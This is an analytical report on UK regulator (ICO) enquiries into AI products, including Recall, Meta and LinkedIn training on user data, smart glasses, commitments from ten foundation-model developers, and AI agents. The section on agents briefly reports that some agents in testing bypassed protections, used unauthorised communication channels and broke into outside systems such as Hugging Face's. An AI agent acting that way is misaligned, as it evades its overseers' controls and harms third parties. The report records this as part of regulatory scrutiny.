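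Lawyers disagreed from the start about how data protection law applied to Recall. Tozer told the BBC that Microsoft would need a lawful basis to record and redisplay users' information, which assumes that Microsoft is the controller. *A total Recall for data protection*, a briefing by the law firm Shoosmiths, takes nearly the opposite view, that the UK GDPR applies only where the processing is "for work use".

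That reading makes the household exemption too broad. Article 2 of the UK GDPR excludes processing by an individual in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", and many activities are neither work nor purely personal. In 2018, for example, the EU's Court of Justice considered notes that Jehovah's Witnesses made about people they visited while preaching from door to door. The preachers were not doing this as a job, but the court held that the exemption did not apply because preaching extended beyond the private sphere. UK courts can still draw on the judgment, which predates Brexit.

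The exemption also protects only the individual. Recital 18, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, lists private correspondence, address books and social networking as examples of household activity. But it says the law does apply to controllers, or processors (which handle data on a controller's behalf), that provide the means for such activity. A social network therefore still has duties under the law when its users are chatting with friends.

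This does not settle Microsoft's position, because the recital covers a supplier only if it is already a controller or processor. A firm that sells a camera is normally neither, whatever its customers photograph. Another recital says only that product makers should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account, while the binding duty of data protection by design falls on the controller.

Microsoft is arguably a controller because it decided what Recall is for, how often it captures the screen, what it extracts and how long it keeps the results by default, and it can change all of this in an update. Its lack of access to the snapshots does not rule this out, because in the Jehovah's Witnesses case the court held that the religious community could be jointly responsible for its members' notes without having access to them. But the community had organised the preaching and had an interest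 in it. Microsoft gains nothing comparable from a particular person's snapshots, and the user decides whether to make them, which apps to leave out and when to delete them.

The switch to opt-in probably weakened the case, because the user now chooses to start the recording. Under the original default, Microsoft would have made that choice for everyone who clicked past the settings. Microsoft remains much more clearly responsible for data that leaves the PC, such as the diagnostic data that Windows may send to the company, depending on the user's settings. The ICO does not appear to have published a view on any of this. In its 2025 statement it mentioned organisations' accountability for complying with the law, which suggests that it thought Microsoft had some duties, but it did not say for which data.

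The uncertainty matters most for other people whose information appears on the user's screen. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, gave the BBC the example of a disappearing Signal message, which Recall could preserve after it had vanished from the chat. The BBC noted that a recipient could always take a screenshot by hand. Recall, however, can save a message without anyone deciding to keep it, in a searchable collection that the sender may not know exists.

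If the recipient uses the PC only privately, the exemption means the sender has no right under the UK GDPR to demand a copy or deletion from the recipient. If Microsoft is not a controller either, the sender has nobody else to ask. Even if Microsoft is a controller, it says it cannot access the keys, so it could not find or delete the message. The filter is not much help to the sender either, because it looks for things like card numbers and passwords and would usually let a private message through.

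The answer is different when Recall is used for work. A self-employed accountant who opens clients' files with Recall running is a controller for the resulting snapshots, even on a personal laptop, and would have to consider them if a client asked for a copy of their data. If an employer enables Recall on staff computers, employees must still opt in, and only the signed-in employee can decrypt the snapshots, so the employer could be answerable for records it cannot open.

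## Meta, LinkedIn and other AI developers: enquiries from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, the month Microsoft postponed Recall, the ICO asked Meta to pause a plan to train generative AI on its Facebook and Instagram users' data. Recall's snapshots stayed on the user's PC, so it was unclear whether Microsoft was a controller at all. Meta was clearly a controller, because it already held its users' data and had chosen a new purpose for it, and the open question was whether those users had a fair chance to refuse.

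### Training AI on users' posts

Meta paused, and on 13 September the ICO (2024) announced that the company had decided to resume after making it simpler for users to object and giving them more time to do so. The ICO did not explain in that statement what had prompted its June request.

If a company relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, people can object to its use of their data, and it must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The length of time people have to object before training matters because an objection made in that time keeps their posts out of the model altogether, and developers cannot easily remove one person's posts afterwards.

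On 20 September 2024, a week after Meta's announcement, the ICO published *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024). The ICO welcomed confirmation from LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, that it had "suspended such model training" on UK users' information. The word "suspended" suggests that some training had already begun. The ICO said it had raised concerns about LinkedIn's approach but did not list them.

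The suspension lasted a year. On 23 September 2025 the ICO updated its statement to say that LinkedIn would resume, having improved its explanations to users, simplified its opt-out settings and lengthened the period for objecting. Meta had made much the same changes in three months, and the ICO did not explain why LinkedIn took longer.

Both companies kept an opt-out system, so they included anyone who missed or ignored the notice. Microsoft had dropped that kind of default for Recall, but the ICO did not insist that Meta or LinkedIn do the same. It asked only for effective safeguards before training started, including "a clear and simple route for users to object".

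The ICO was careful not to endorse the result. It said that it had "not provided regulatory approval" for Meta's processing and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate ongoing compliance. It did not repeat the phrase about approval for LinkedIn, but said that its assessment rested on the information then available and that LinkedIn was also responsible for ongoing compliance. The ICO therefore remained free to act later, and neither company could claim that the regulator had cleared its plans. But users did not learn whether the ICO thought the training was lawful. The ICO had evidently formed some view of LinkedIn's revised plan, but it gave only its conclusion.

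The evidence that the ICO caused these changes is much stronger than for Recall. Meta paused after the ICO made a specific request, and LinkedIn suspended its training after the ICO raised concerns. Both accounts come from the ICO itself, which repeated them more briefly on its January 2026 page about its influence on AI products. They do not establish how far other pressure contributed.

### Meta's smart glasses

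In March 2026 the ICO wrote to Meta about its camera-equipped smart glasses, after Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya had seen intimate footage from them. People were already wearing the glasses, so the ICO could only find out what Meta had done and press for changes.

Like Recall, the glasses can capture people without their agreement. A wearer who films a family dinner for private purposes probably falls under the household exemption. But once Meta receives the footage and has people review it, the company is using it for its own purpose and is much more clearly a controller. Meta remains responsible if it hires contractors to do the reviewing, because a controller answers for the firms that handle data on its behalf. The UK GDPR's restrictions on sending personal data abroad would also apply to footage that reviewers watched in Kenya.

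An opt-out like the one Meta offered on Facebook would do little for the other people at a dinner where someone's glasses are recording. They may not know about the recording, and they have no settings to change.

Someone made a Freedom of Information Act request for the ICO's correspondence with Meta. The ICO's *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), a disclosure log entry dated 30 March, gives the outcome as "Information withheld" and does not name the exemption. The entry suggests that correspondence existed, but does not disclose what the ICO asked or how Meta answered. In its first reply about Worldcoin, by contrast, the ICO had refused to confirm whether it held the information requested.

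### The October 2026 report on ten developers

Meta and LinkedIn could at least notify their own account holders. Developers also train large models on text from across the web, and they cannot contact most of the people mentioned in it. The ICO began consulting on generative AI in January 2024 and received more than 200 responses. *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, which the ICO published in December 2024, reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. The ICO had also refined its position on the lawful basis for collecting data from the web and on how developers should build people's rights into their models.

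The ICO then began supervising the developers directly. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*, reports that it set up a programme in 2025 for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other AI tools. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. Stan attributes the outcome to two years of scrutiny, which must include work from before the programme began.

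On 8 October 2026 the regulator, by then the Information Commission but still publishing as the ICO, named ten companies that had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused its supervision of an eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

According to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, the ICO expects developers that train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce the risk. The first three expectations restate duties that already apply to any controller. The fourth is more demanding in practice, because developers must show that their safeguards work as well as describe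 them.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes two of the commitments. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users and now explains the separate purposes for which it processes their data at different stages of model development. Apple said it would add details to its privacy documentation and legitimate interests assessment about why it processes training data, its safety measures and the filters that exclude some material.

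Both commitments are mainly about documents. A clearer policy helps people find out whether a developer might hold their data, and a fuller assessment gives the ICO something to check. Neither commitment, as described, requires the company to collect less data. Apple had not yet fulfilled its commitment when the ICO announced it. The ICO says it is monitoring progress (DIGIT, *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*, 2026).

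The ICO also admitted that the way companies now train foundation models "present[s] technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law. It is raising what it calls the "boundaries of the law" with the government. The hardest problem concerns special category data, because anyone who copies large parts of the web will collect remarks about people's health, religion and sex lives. Article 9 of the UK GDPR forbids processing such data unless one of a list of conditions applies. One condition covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but not a post about a neighbour's illness. Another is explicit consent, which is impractical to obtain at that scale. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, calls this a known problem without a solution, since no condition fits model development neatly.

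The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national authorities together, has proposed a partial solution in draft guidelines that Jameson describes. Building on a court ruling about search engines, the guidelines suggest that incidental collection of special category data might escape the strict ban, case by case, if four conditions hold. The processing must resemble what a search engine does, the developer must not have intended to collect the data, it must have been genuinely difficult to tell beforehand that the data would be caught, and the developer must take measures against spreading it. The first condition seems hard for a chatbot to meet, because a chatbot composes answers rather than just pointing to existing pages. The guidelines do not bind the UK regulator.

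The ICO's report also takes a position on whether a trained model can itself contain personal data. If it can, everyone who holds a copy may have duties to the people whose data it contains, including those who ask for deletion; otherwise, most of those duties end with the training data. Poireault notes that the ICO pointed to growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data from models, including email signatures and passwords. This evidence makes it hard to argue that no model contains personal data.

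### Questions about AI agents

On the day it published the report, the ICO confirmed new enquiries about AI agents, which use software and websites to carry out tasks with little supervision. It had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to DIGIT, some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

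The ICO made these enquiries partly because of how agents behaved during tests, before or apart from any consumer launch. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". However, it can be hard to identify the controller when one company builds the model, another turns it into an agent and a customer gives the instructions.

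The ICO put that question to the industry in a separate six-week public call for evidence. Its six themes included the security of agents, the records they keep and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO published the call's 30 questions, unlike those in its enquiries to the three developers. Some are quite technical, such as those about logs that reveal tampering and about keeping one session's data apart from another's (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The answers will feed into guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

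Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, four days after the call closed. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Paul Arnold said the ICO had been clear with Meta before the launch about the company's duties, particularly that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. In 2024 the ICO had asked Microsoft only about users' privacy.

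Meta also agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the ICO can examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. This goes further than anything the ICO announced for Recall or Worldcoin, but it is voluntary, and the ICO did not say what Meta must report, how often, or whether the public will see any of it. The ICO repeated that Meta was responsible for complying with the law. The Financial Conduct Authority took a firmer tone, according to The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). It warned technology firms that calling themselves technology providers would not exempt them from financial regulation if their agents gave financial advice or made payments.

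### Critics of the ICO's approach

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights in the UK, objects to the ICO closing complaints about Meta from people who had asked it for a decision. David Erdos, a data protection scholar at the University of Cambridge, has documented a fall in the ICO's formal enforcement, with figures for 2024/25. This raises a concern about deterrence, because companies have less reason to answer an informal letter if they doubt that anything will follow.

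The ICO argues that it can protect more people by intervening early. In February 2026 a senior official stressed working with AI developers to build privacy into products before release (Hersey, 2026, *UK data watchdog to use new powers*). The official also said the ICO's new powers under the 2025 Act would help it regulate AI companies. In October the ICO said it would keep working with developers that "engage constructively" but would intervene where organisations exposed people to avoidable harm or went ahead without adequate safeguards.

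Ministers have encouraged the cooperative side of this approach. In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked the ICO for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and the ICO (2026) responded in May with plans to give businesses more certainty and consumers more trust in AI. The ICO's *A year in review* lists both supporting business and protecting the public among the regulator's aims. A critic could reasonably worry that a regulator with both aims will prefer negotiating changes to imposing fines.

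Early engagement worked best in the Meta and LinkedIn training cases. Both companies paused training while the ICO talked to them, whereas Snap's chatbot stayed on the market through thirteen months of formal and informal proceedings. A fine years later would not have removed anyone's posts from a model. But the Open Rights Group's objection has force here too. People who believed that Meta needed consent got a better objection form but no answer to the legal question. The ICO could have secured the pause informally and still published its view of the law.

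The argument about acting early doesn't fit the smart glasses well, because contractors had reportedly already seen the footage. People recorded by the glasses need to know what happened to the images and whether Meta broke the law. A letter is a sensible way to begin finding out, but the ICO withheld the correspondence, so they had to rely on its judgement and on Meta's account.

The case for supervision is more mixed for the foundation models. Supervision reached ten companies at once, including DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that might have been difficult to pursue through an order or a fine. Penalising one company would not have supplied the condition missing from Article 9, a gap that affects all of them. However, the ICO has acknowledged that standard training practices are hard to reconcile with the law, and the changes it describes leave those practices largely in place. It could have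 published a separate assessment of each company, which would have let outsiders judge whether the commitments matched the risks.

The Grok case is the best evidence that the ICO escalates enquiries into formal investigations. After reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of women and children, the regulator wrote to X and xAI to ask what safeguards they had, according to Digital Look's *UK data watchdog quizzes Elon Musk's X over Grok AI*. In February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations. It said at the time that it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach (ICO, 2026), and the investigations were still under way in October.

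The ICO has also issued fines since the period that Erdos studied, though none of the following was for training an AI model. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* lists penalties against Reddit and MediaLab.AI over children's data, and one of £18,000 against the charity Birthlink over the security of its records. The ICO issued ten more, totalling £1,445,000, under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which mainly cover marketing messages and cookies.

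A fall in formal enforcement could mean that the ICO's informal work leads companies to correct problems sooner, or that the ICO lets more breaches pass. Enforcement figures would fall in either case, and the ICO seldom publishes enough about an enquiry for outsiders to tell which happened.
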